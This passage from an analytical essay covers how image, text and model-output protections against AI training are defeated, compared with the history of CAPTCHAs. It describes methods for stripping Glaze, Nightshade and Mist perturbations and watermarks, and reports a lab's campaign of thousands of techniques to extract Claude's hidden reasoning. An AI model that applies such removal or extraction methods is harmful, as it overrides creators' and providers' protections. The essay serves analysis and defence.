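- IMPRESS++, a modified version of IMPRESS, needs access to the generator's inner workings.

Noisy upscaling differs only slightly from a method the Chicago group had tested and dismissed. That group compressed each picture as a JPEG before upscaling it, and the upscaler exaggerated the compression flaws. But the upscaler is good at removing random noise, because its developers trained it on noisy pictures. Hönig and colleagues added noise instead of compressing the pictures, and the upscaler removed much of the perturbation along with the noise.

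For the user study they chose ten artists, five historical and five living, and fine-tuned on 18 pictures by each. They generated pictures for ten prompts per artist. Online workers then compared an imitation made from protected art with one made from unprotected art, five workers to a pair. One group of comparisons asked which picture looked better, and another asked which matched the artist's style. The success rate is

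(times workers preferred the imitation from protected art) ÷ (10 prompts × 5 workers)

A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference the workers could see, and a rate near zero means it worked. Glaze's own evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. Without any countermeasure, workers preferred the imitation from Glaze-protected art about 30% of the time. Noisy upscaling raised the median above 40% for all three tools, and it worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%). The more complicated IMPRESS++ was not significantly better.

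The best of the four results for each prompt beat the imitations from unprotected art. This comparison favors the countermeasures, because the trainer gets four tries with them and only one with unprotected art, but a real trainer can try as many times as they like.

The protection varied a lot between artists. The best-protected artists were often those whose style the generator copied badly even from unprotected pictures, and the tools give artists no way to check how well they are protected. The judges were not artists, because most artists the researchers approached did not want to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinions count too, since they may be the customers. This seems right for buyers of cheap illustrations, but less so for art directors.

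Most of what the researchers used was available before the tools came out, so a trainer could have removed the protection as soon as artists began posting protected pictures.

### The Glaze team's reply and version 2.1

Hönig's group told the tool makers about its results before publishing. In a note on the Glaze website, the Chicago group confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. Its main technical objection was that the upscaler replaces many of the artist's pixels with guesses, so removing more of the perturbation may also remove more of the style. Flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are therefore more vulnerable than heavily textured ones. The Chicago group released version 2.1 with changes meant to resist noisy upscaling.

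The group first tested its own imitation of the upscaler. Hönig and colleagues then shared their code, which produced better pictures, and the group added those results to the note. Its evidence is a set of example pictures in a few styles, without ratings from artists or anyone else. The examples make it plausible that results depend on style, but they can't show how often version 2.1 works. Hönig's user study can't either, because it covered only version 1.1.1. After the study ended, Hönig and colleagues found version 2.0 similarly ineffective, and they wrote that 2.1 was made to resist their particular methods.

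The two groups disagree more about what an imperfect tool is worth. The Chicago group compares Glaze to spam filters, firewalls and anti-virus programs, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It expects artists to protect their pictures again with each new version. But a new version, like an update to Fawkes, helps only with art that nobody has collected yet.

Hönig and colleagues, like Radiya-Dixit and colleagues before them, worry that a weak tool leads people to post more. The worry has some basis, since half of those in the survey who posted online were thinking of posting less. But an artist who has to post to find work loses little beyond some image quality by using Glaze. Neither group measured how many artists changed what they posted because of the tool.

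### LightShed

Foerster worked out a countermeasure with colleagues in Germany and the United States that depends on the tools being public. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, ran pictures through the tools to get matching protected and unprotected copies, then trained a network to pick out the perturbation. The method has three steps:

1. Detect: the network takes in a picture and puts out its estimate of the perturbation. A measure of how much structure that estimate contains shows whether the picture is protected.
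2. Reconstruct: for a protected picture, the estimate δ̂ serves as a copy of what the tool added.
3. Remove: the trainer subtracts it, so the cleaned picture is x − δ̂.

LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no unprotected ones in the researchers' test. The Chicago group's filters had caught fewer than half, but they relied on general signs such as high loss, whereas LightShed learned the specific patterns Nightshade leaves. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that Glaze and Nightshade leave regular patterns tied to each picture's content. Using both tools on the same picture made the protection easier to detect.

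Foerster and colleagues report that a single LightShed network can recognize pictures protected by different tools. Outside evidence on how well LightShed cleans pictures is less favorable. A team led from Virginia Tech obtained a version that LightShed's makers had trained for Mist, used it to clean Mist-protected pictures of cats, and trained an image generator on the results. Judges preferred the output of a generator trained on pictures that had never been protected in more than 85% of comparisons.

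The team concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist. But the same study found no significant difference between unprotected pictures and untreated Mist-protected ones, so LightShed may instead have damaged the pictures. Only 15 people took part in that comparison, so both interpretations are uncertain.

The LightShed website offers the code by e-mail request, for research only. This restriction slows down individuals more than companies, which could build their own versions from the published description and the free tools.

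### General image models as cleaners

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2026) mainly wanted to know whether anyone still needs a special tool to remove the protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, they gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". With the open models, this is diffusion purification again, done on a compressed version of the picture and guided by the prompt.

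The table shows what happened to five kinds of protection. The team used the same method on all of them and picked the best of up to eight prompts.

| Protection | Purpose | What the team measured | Protected | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Blocks deepfake editing of a face | Edited faces that still match the person | 0% | 77.8% |
| SIREN | Leaves a trace in any generator trained on the pictures | Generated pictures that reveal the trace | 100% | 1.6% |
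| Mist | Blocks style mimicry | Imitations with Van Gogh among a classifier's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| PRC | Marks pictures made by AI | Pictures whose mark is still detectable | 100% | 25.8% |
| VINE | Marks existing pictures | Pictures whose mark is still detectable | 100% | 87.8% |

VINE was resistant because it hides its watermark in broad shapes instead of fine detail. But it concentrated the watermark at the image's edges, and cropping off 0.7% of the image reduced detection to 6.6%.

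For Mist, the instruction did better than a specialized method from 2024, which reached 48.2%. But the test used Van Gogh's style, which Stable Diffusion has already learned well. The classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the imitations. In the comparison with LightShed, judges often preferred the cat pictures cleaned by OpenAI's GPT-4o even to those from clean training data, but that preference is weak evidence about whether a painter's style survived.

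Pleimling and colleagues did not test Glaze or Nightshade. Hönig's group had already cleaned Glaze pictures with an older general model, Stable Diffusion XL, which weakened the protection but worked less well than noisy upscaling. In most of the 2026 tests, newer and larger models removed more of the protection than older ones did, so the tools for cleaning a picture protected today will probably improve each year.

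The team also tried to repair two of the protections by including the cleaning model in the program that computes the perturbation. With UnGANable, about 17% of the 17 pictures tested kept their protection after cleaning, and with SIREN none did. The optimization stopped making progress almost as soon as the cleaner was included.

### Protection as a price

The Chicago group defends Nightshade as a deterrent, which doesn't require it to be unbeatable. Requests not to train, such as opt-out lists and robots.txt files, which list what automated programs should leave alone on a website, depend on the trainer's goodwill. Nightshade is meant to impose a cost on trainers who ignore them. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes the group as wanting to raise the cost of unlicensed data until licensing becomes "a viable alternative". Ben Zhao, who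 leads the project, made the same argument to Scientific American. He also expected developers to respond, conceding in Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) that a "cat and mouse" game was likely.

Motoyama and colleagues judged CAPTCHAs as a price in the same way, but a company that trains a cleaner, like one that retrains a face recognizer, pays most of the cost only once. Suppose the training cost $1 million and the company used the cleaner on 600 million pictures:

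$1,000,000 ÷ 600,000,000 ≈ $0.0017 per picture

Licensing the same pictures at one cent each would cost $6 million. These figures are only an illustration, but a fixed cost comes to less per picture as the collection grows. The deterrent is therefore weakest against the largest companies and stronger against a small one with little engineering help.

Shan and colleagues have a better answer for the case where detection works. A trainer who finds Nightshade pictures can leave them out, so the perturbation serves as a "do-not-train" label that the trainer has a selfish reason to obey. LightShed's 99.98% detection rate could therefore help artists who want to stay out of training data, but not those who want to be paid, because a company that can skip their pictures has no need to license them.

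A person copying one artist can clean 18 pictures with little computing, but doing so takes some knowledge, so a casual imitator may give up or choose an unprotected artist. This deterrent is hard to sustain when imitators share their models, as they do on the website CivitAI, because only one of them has to clean the pictures.

There seems to be no public evidence that a company has bought licenses, skipped protected pictures or cleaned them because of these tools. Some companies do limit their training data. Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images had promised to cover users' legal costs for generators trained on pictures they had the right to use, but according to the 2024 article on Nightshade, they did so because of copyright concerns, and the tool was only days old. Lawsuits by artists and studios could also explain any later licensing. According to the University of Cambridge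 (2025), Disney and Universal sued the generator company Midjourney in June 2025, and Getty was suing Stability AI in London.

In March 2025, users made a wave of pictures imitating the animation company Studio Ghibli with OpenAI's image model. After a public argument about copyright, OpenAI began blocking some requests for living artists' styles. This restricts what users can request but doesn't change what the model has learned.

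The evidence of attempts to clean protected pictures concerns people outside the companies that train models. Within three months of Glaze's release, several groups had tried to get past it, one of them by repeatedly smoothing the pixels, and the Chicago researchers found that the protection held. Companies would have little reason to announce that they had cleaned pictures whose owners had objected to their use. Glaze and Nightshade had almost nine million combined downloads by June 2025, which indicates demand for protection but not what trainers did with the pictures.

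## 2023 to 2026: protecting text and model outputs from training

Perturbing a picture works because a pixel value can change by 3% without anyone noticing. With text, a writer can only keep a word or replace it, and readers notice when many words are replaced. A developer can also have a language model paraphrase the text before training, which keeps the meaning but discards the exact wording that carries the perturbation. Some developers already rewrite web pages this way to get cleaner training data, so they could remove a protection without knowing it was there.

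### Unlearnable text

The method behind unlearnable pictures is also hard to apply to text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. A program can calculate which small change to those numbers would lower the model's loss, but the changed list usually doesn't correspond to any token. The program has to search for real tokens that change the numbers in roughly that direction and try them one by one.

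*Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) adapted Huang and colleagues' two-level method to text with a search of this kind. The adapted method worked, but few writers could have used it because it needed batches of texts and knowledge of the model's architecture. Its substitutions also sometimes changed a text's meaning, despite rules intended to prevent that.

The three researchers then extracted simple patterns from the altered texts that people could add to their own writing. The patterns worked for both text classification and question answering, on models the researchers had not designed them against, even when only a small share of users added them. They are easy to use because they didn't depend on a particular text or dataset, so everyone could use the same one. But a trainer who learns a pattern that thousands of people share can search for it and delete it.

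Work on larger models is recent. RegText (2025) adds rare words that are typical of a task, so that a pretrained model learns to rely on those words and does worse on texts without them. *TextCloak* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make its changes and describes itself as the first study of unlearnable examples for large language models that follow instructions and reason.

TextCloak is meant to stop unauthorized fine-tuning, so it might suit a company that owns a set of worked answers. A blogger's posts are more likely to end up in pretraining, the first stage of training, among billions of other pages. Poisoned documents can change a model's behavior during pretraining, but most bloggers only want their writing left out of the training data.

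### Tests and decoys for crawlers

From 2024 on, many site owners tried to block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Some put a CAPTCHA or a similar check in front of their pages. Like any CAPTCHA operator, these owners can change the test later, but a new test can't affect the clean copy that a crawler has already taken.

Other sites use proof-of-work pages, which make the visitor's browser do some computing before the real page loads. With Anubis, a free program released in 2025, the browser has to find a number that, when combined with some text from the site and put through a scrambling function, gives a result starting with a set number of zeros. The browser can only find one by trial and error, but the site can check it in a single step.

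If the result has to start with four zeros and each digit has 16 possible values, the browser needs an average of

16⁴ = 65,536 tries

A laptop can solve the puzzle for one page in about a second. A crawler would need about 65 billion tries to solve the puzzles for a million pages, but a modern graphics card can make more than a billion tries per second and would finish in about a minute. Someone with an old phone may wait longer for one page than a data center needs for thousands. Proof of work does stop crawlers that can't run the puzzle's code, and it slows down the rest.

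In 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads crawlers into a maze of decoy pages instead of blocking them. The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers* quotes the company as explaining that "blocking malicious bots can alert the attacker that you are on to them". A CAPTCHA gives a solver this kind of feedback on every attempt, and researchers used reCAPTCHA v3's score to train a program to beat it. A crawler in the maze keeps receiving pages and gets no clear sign that it has been detected.

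*Scraping the Web?* explains how the maze works. An open model writes factual pages about science in advance, and Cloudflare stores them. The protected site contains links to these pages that human visitors can't see and that search engines are told to ignore. A crawler that disregards those instructions follows the links and spends its time on text unrelated to the site. Because the pages are factual, they don't poison a model trained on them.

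Cloudflare also studies which visitors follow the hidden links and trains its bot detection on the results, so a crawler caught on one site may be easier to recognize on another. A careful crawler could avoid the maze by working out which links a person would see.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much time crawlers waste in the maze or whether any AI company collected less text because of it. Cloudflare still offered the maze in August 2026, according to its documentation (*AI Labyrinth*, 2026), but that is little evidence of whether it works.

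### Antidistillation sampling

AI companies also want to protect the text their models write. In distillation, a trainer collects the answers of a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on them. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The most useful material for distillation is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer.

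Here the data owner is the company that runs the teacher model. It has an advantage over the photographer because its model generates a new answer to every question, so the company can perturb each answer and change the method at any time.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed doing this while the teacher writes. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Several tokens would often do equally well, and the method favors those that would harm a student trained on them. It has four steps:

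1. The owner chooses a surrogate model to stand in for the unknown student. A program calculates g, the direction of change in the surrogate's parameters θ that would most quickly make it worse at a chosen task, such as math problems.
2. The program makes a second copy of the surrogate and moves its parameters a tiny distance ε in that direction.
3. For each possible next token, the program compares how likely the two copies think it is:

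   Δ = [ log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ) ] / ε

4. The teacher picks its next token with a probability proportional to

   exp( (1/τ) · log p_teacher(token) + λ · Δ )

Here τ is the temperature, which sets how random the teacher's choices are, and λ sets the strength of the perturbation. Δ is positive for tokens to which the worsened copy assigns higher probability. Training a student on such a token moves its parameters partly in the harmful direction. Measuring that harm directly would require a training step and a new test for every token in the vocabulary, while computing Δ takes two runs of a small model for each token the teacher writes.

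Suppose the teacher model would choose "So" two times in three and "Hence" one time in three, and that λ · Δ is 0 for "So" and 1 for "Hence". With τ set to 1, the method multiplies the weight of "Hence" by e, about 2.72, so the teacher picks it 58% of the time. This change wouldn't matter to a reader, but thousands like it could teach a student model bad habits.

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a surrogate and student with 3 billion each. The surrogate and student came from different model families, so the perturbation had to transfer. The teacher could still get 70% of its answers right while producing traces that left the student worse than if it had not been distilled. When the researchers instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did that badly.

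This makes the traces harder to read. With a mild setting, where the teacher was 82% accurate, one trace reads almost normally, with a few slips. At 70.8% accuracy, another begins with the word "fiber" repeated and a statement that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, a kind of message between computers. The problem is about a painter's sales, and the trace goes on to solve it correctly.

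### Trainers who notice and adapt

A trainer who sees a math solution begin with "fiber" will probably throw it out. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text and loops of repeated words. DOGe, another 2025 method, produces text that changes the subject abruptly or repeats a point in different words. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes a less noticeable method, based on its finding that a few sentences in a trace matter much more than the others.

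*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes reasoning traces that switch to another language in the middle of an English problem. It uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for a model that gets the right answer but damages its reasoning. Measuring only the teacher model's accuracy misses this damage, but a person using the model for help with algebra would notice it immediately.

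Other methods try to keep the reasoning readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites each trace so that a person gets the same information but a student model learns less from it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the trace. Paraphrasing the traces with DIPPER, a 2023 program, didn't restore the student's performance, but the paper calls this a legacy attack, and trainers now have much better models for rewriting text.

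Two papers from the first half of 2026 criticized how researchers test these methods. Allouah (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, compared ordinary student models with adaptive ones that gave more weight to the most valuable examples. The adaptive students recovered much more of the teacher's ability on two sets of math problems. Against these students, the protections that need more computation were not much better than a simple one that combines the teacher with a surrogate student during text generation.

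Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, showed that whether antidistillation sampling counts as effective depends on what researchers assume about the trainer. They want every test to specify how many questions the trainer can ask, what other data it has, and how it can use the teacher model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made a similar demand about tests of protections for face photos five years earlier.

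The most damaging result came in September 2026, 17 months after Savani and colleagues posted their method. Earlier tests had measured the student model immediately after distillation, but developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) added that stage.

The researchers tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on clean traces, and better than a model trained without distillation. The damage from the strongest setting lasted, but at that setting the teacher performed too poorly to be worth copying. The researchers doubt that any company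 would accept even the 10% loss.

They explain that distillation mainly widens the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably. A perturbed trace can lower the student's accuracy but still teach it an approach it would not have found alone. Trainers who follow distillation with reinforcement learning don't need to know about the protection, because they would do that extra training anyway.

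The student model in this experiment had only half a billion parameters, and all the problems were mathematical. The result may not hold for other tasks, particularly those where a program can't check the answers as easily.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning their models write and show customers only a summary and the final answer. This should be more durable than a perturbation, because paraphrasing can't restore text that the trainer never received.

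But the summary still contains a lot that is useful for training. Javaheri and colleagues trained some small student models on material derived from the visible summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and others on the full hidden reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two groups did about equally well. The researchers told the companies about their results before publishing.

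A company could reveal less, but that would also make its model less useful to honest customers. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does someone collecting proofs to train a rival model. Javaheri and colleagues therefore expect little from protections that treat each answer separately. They suggest looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, although people collecting training data can spread their requests over many accounts.

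Trainers have also tried to extract hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one AI lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic also found that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, had recovered full reasoning from a coded reference that Anthropic's service returns instead of the reasoning itself. Anthropic said it was introducing new defenses.

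### The 2026 distillation dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others were distilling their models without permission. Google described one case involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and the model's response, to three Chinese companies that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

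| Company | Reported by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026, for May to July | Over 23 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | Over 151 million |

The September figures are much larger, so detecting and banning accounts had not stopped the practice. They include only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and they don't show how many more there would have been without those measures. Anthropic reported no attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

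The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

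The agencies advise AI companies to share information, watch for suspicious accounts, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering only suspects' answers would spare most customers the loss of quality that antidistillation sampling imposes on everyone. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures, so these trainers are already adapting to defenses.

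China's commerce ministry had rejected the accusations in July, after US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model. It called them baseless and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Officials from the two countries discussed the matter in Chengdu that month. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official said the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

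Distillation is common and not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. Reuters reported that a US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### Resellers and CAPTCHA-solving services

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so labs there mostly go through resellers, known as "transfer stations". These resellers send requests from many customers through large networks of accounts, which hides who is making each request. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and opened new ones when Anthropic banned existing ones. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

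Like transfer stations, CAPTCHA-solving services are intermediaries, but they sell a human skill that the customer's program lacks rather than access that the customer isn't allowed to have. Anthropic says resellers often open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, which a solving service doesn't need to do.

It is harder to compare them on price. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged

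16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account

If a fraudulent account cost $1 to set up (an invented figure), each exchange would cost about 0.15 cents more. Banning accounts sooner would raise the cost per exchange, just as closing e-mail accounts sooner raises a spammer's costs. But the public reports don't seem to include the resellers' prices, so outsiders can't tell whether the bans make distillation expensive or only inconvenient.

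A site can close an account opened with a bought CAPTCHA answer, but Anthropic can't take back answers a lab has already collected. Those answers may lose value quickly, though. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could leave a lab without new outputs to train its next model on, but the models it has already trained would keep what they learned.

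## Which parts of the CAPTCHA record carry over to published data

A website can change its next CAPTCHA, and an AI company that suspects distillation can likewise change its next answer. But the owner of a published photograph can't change the copies that others have already collected. The table compares a CAPTCHA with a published item that has a protective perturbation.

| Feature | CAPTCHA | Published data |
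|---|---|---|
| Who moves last | The operator, who can change the test after a solver beats it | The trainer, who picks a method after the owner publishes |
| Whether the defender can replace the defense | Yes, for every later visitor | Only on new items, since collected copies keep the old perturbation |
| Whether the defender notices a failure | Often, from a shift in the pass rate or a surge of spam | Rarely, because the owner usually can't query the trained model |
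| How long a break stays useful | Until the test changes, which took 40 days in one reCAPTCHA case | As long as the item is worth training on |
| What the other side can outsource | Solving, to hired people | Cleaning, to free tools; replacing the item, to licensors or hired creators |
| What people tolerate | A few seconds of work, though some visitors leave | A faint change on every copy they see |
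| What the defense guards | Access at one moment, such as a new account or a ticket | A picture worth cents in bulk, or a face or style that stays recognizable for years |

### Why the operator's advantage doesn't transfer

Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that solving software remained viable mainly against CAPTCHAs that stayed the same or changed slowly. Some well-run sites kept spare CAPTCHAs ready and switched to them when the pass rate changed, so a new solver had little time to earn back its cost. A published picture never changes, so writing software to defeat its perturbation is worthwhile, as it was for unchanging CAPTCHAs.

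The data owner also has no equivalent of the CAPTCHA pass rate. An artist can type their own name into a public image generator and look at the results, but by then the company has finished training.

The trainer's technical task is easier too. Adversarial training has to prepare a model for perturbations designed against that same model. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that the owner's perturbation is already fixed, so the trainer's model only has to withstand the changes in the collected pictures.

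The amount of distortion people will tolerate still limits both CAPTCHAs and data perturbations. In July 2026, *DiffUE* listed combining strong resistance to adaptive retraining with good image quality among the field's unsolved problems.

### A simple cost model

*Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, a Microsoft paper, argues that computer security's traditional aim of stopping every possible attack makes little sense against criminals who are after money, because they have limited gains and real costs and need methods that work on many targets. Many technically possible attacks would lose money. The same reasoning applies to a trainer deciding whether a protected picture is worth the trouble.

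The trainer can break the protection, buy a clean copy or an equivalent picture, pay people to make a replacement, or wait for a better model. Protection holds while

min( break, buy, pay people, wait ) > v

where v is what the item is worth to the trainer. The cost of breaking the protection, per item, is

F/N + m

F is the one-time cost of developing the break, N is the number of items it works on, and m is the computing cost of applying it to one item.

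An attacker can spread the cost of breaking a CAPTCHA only over the solves made before the operator changes the puzzle. In 2010, a $10,000 solver needed 20 million correct answers in that time to cost less than hired labor. A trainer who breaks a perturbation tool can spread the cost over every item that the tool ever protected and the trainer has collected, including items from years before the break.

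Suppose a company spends $50,000 on a purifier and $0.001 per picture to run it. These are invented numbers. If ten million of the company's pictures carry perturbations from one shared tool, each costs

$50,000 ÷ 10,000,000 + $0.001 = $0.006

If the purifier works only on one artist's 100 pictures, because they have a perturbation of their own, each costs

$50,000 ÷ 100 + $0.001 ≈ $500

For comparison, Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (2024) reported that the stock-picture site Freepik had licensed most of its 200 million images to two large technology companies at 2 to 4 cents each. Photobucket, an old photo-hosting site, was discussing 5 cents to $1 per photo, and the data company Defined.ai said buyers generally paid $1 to $2.

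An ordinary picture of a harbor is unlikely to be worth more to a trainer than another picture of a harbor, so the cheapest of these prices is a rough ceiling on v for common subjects. At 3 cents per substitute, cleaning becomes the cheaper route once the purifier works on more than

$50,000 ÷ ($0.03 − $0.001) ≈ 1.7 million pictures

Passing that number would require no more than one protected picture for every five of the almost nine million downloads of Glaze and Nightshade, if a single company had collected all the pictures and one purifier worked on both tools.

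AI developers can sometimes buy a clean copy without involving the owner. Photobucket changed its terms in October 2023 to give itself the "unrestricted right" to sell uploaded content for AI training. It may still be able to sell the clean originals that a photographer stored there years ago, even if the photographer now perturbs every new upload. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the people who had created the data.

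Paying people to make new data helps a model trainer less than paying people to solve CAPTCHAs helped a spammer. Reuters describes data companies that hire short-term workers to make pictures and voice recordings. Making a picture usually takes much longer than the ten or so seconds it takes to solve a CAPTCHA, so each one costs far more. New pictures also can't always replace the protected ones. They may be enough for a company that needs more pictures of harbors, but a company building a face recognizer needs photos of the particular people it should recognize.

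Waiting is useless to someone who wants concert tickets today, but a trainer can store a picture for years. Suppose a picture is worth 3 cents now and loses a fifth of its value each year (another invented figure). After two years it is worth

3 cents × 0.8² = 1.92 cents

so the delay costs the trainer about 1.1 cents. Apart from storage, waiting can't cost more than the item is worth. In this model, a perturbation therefore holds against a patient trainer only if the item loses all its value before a better method arrives. The many-round game for face photos leads to the same conclusion, but the model also puts a price on the delay, which may be worth a lot to the owner of a picture that dates quickly.

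Using pictures without permission also carries a legal risk, a cost that doesn't shrink as N grows. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a 2025 settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, over unauthorized copies. If the chance of having to pay that much for an item were 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure), the risk would add 3 cents to the item's cost, five times the $0.006 for cleaning it.

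Motoyama and colleagues report that Ticketmaster used a US law against bypassing access controls to win a default judgment against RMG Technologies, which sold software for getting past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA. This small precedent might not carry over to perturbed images, because a court might not treat a faint perturbation as an access control when anyone can still view the picture.

### Shared tools, individual variety and general cleaners

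Each new user of a shared tool adds to N and so reduces the work per picture of breaking it, including for existing users' pictures. Attackers had the same reason to concentrate on popular CAPTCHAs. Over 82 days, Motoyama and colleagues recorded about 28,000 puzzles at the worker site PixProfit, and 81% of them were either Microsoft's or reCAPTCHA. A small site with its own test could hope that nobody would bother to write a solver for it. The solving service Antigate had its own test, which asked new customers to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic.

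Sharing a tool also works against owners who want to bargain together. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes the value of one more work in a huge training collection as often close to zero, so buyers and sellers usually have to bargain over whole collections. Anna Kazlauskas, who runs Vana, a company that pools people's personal data, told MIT News that "My data on its own isn't that valuable", according to Quartz (2026). Vana typically paid each person a few dollars.

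If each picture is worth 3 cents to a trainer, a pool of ten million is worth $300,000 and costs $60,000 to clean. A pool of 100 is worth $3, and nobody would spend $50,000 to clean it. With these numbers, a pool valuable enough to negotiate over is also big enough to be worth cleaning.

Giving every owner a different perturbation would avoid this. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, another Microsoft paper, explains that an attacker who has to work on each victim separately can profitably attack only the most valuable ones, and so ignores almost everyone. Its example is wealth, where fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. A trainer facing a $50,000 bill per artist would likewise pay it only for the few whose style could earn that much back.

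It is hard to make the perturbations different enough from one another. Even if a program gives each user a different perturbation, a trainer can run it thousands of times and learn what its outputs have in common. The random choices in Fawkes didn't prevent this, and the individual variety in the $500 example depends on someone finding a method that would.

General image models weaken this approach further. For a cleaner like the ones Pleimling and colleagues tested, N includes pictures from every tool it works on, and people who wanted a good image editor have already paid most of F. Giving each owner a different perturbation then adds little to the trainer's cost.

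Pleimling and colleagues also tested how much knowing the protection tool helps an attacker. When they cleaned UnGANable pictures with SDXL, an older open model, 63.7% of the edited faces still matched the person. Training SDXL on matched protected and unprotected pictures raised that to 69.7%, but a newer model, SD3, reached 77.8% without such training. An attacker could gain more from switching to a newer model than from training on the tool's output.

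Specialized methods still work better in some cases. In one test, the team tried to remove Tree-Ring, a watermark that changes the broad structure of AI-made pictures. With some cropping, UnMarker, a tool built to remove watermarks, cut the share of pictures with a detectable mark to 18%, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o cut it to 56%. This is only indirect evidence that a protection built into broad shapes could survive general cleaners, because a watermark doesn't have to disrupt training.

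The running cost m can also be significant. Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o on only some of their pictures because of its price. If a commercial model charged 4 cents per picture (a hypothetical price), cleaning a common stock image would cost at least as much as licensing a similar one from Freepik.

### Five predictions from the CAPTCHA record

1. Researchers will beat a widely shared protection within about two years of its release, the typical life of a text CAPTCHA. This is borne out so far. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues beat both Fawkes and LowKey in 2021, about a year after the first Fawkes release, and Hönig and colleagues beat Glaze in 2024, the year after it came out. BAIT, FUSE and DUNE are too new to count either way.

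2. Progress made for other purposes will defeat protections that nobody is trying to beat. This is mostly borne out. A Google system built for house numbers could read reCAPTCHA, and later, ordinary fine-tuning of pretrained models weakened most unlearnable examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning also undid most of the damage from the milder settings of antidistillation sampling. But LowKey still worked against a face recognizer released two months after it.

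3. Replacing a beaten defense will restore protection. This is contradicted for items already online. The new version of Fawkes left only a 6% error rate for people who had perturbed half their photos with the old one. Even for CAPTCHAs, replacing the perturbation had only a temporary effect in Salman and Bicakci's simulated year, where the solver recovered every month.

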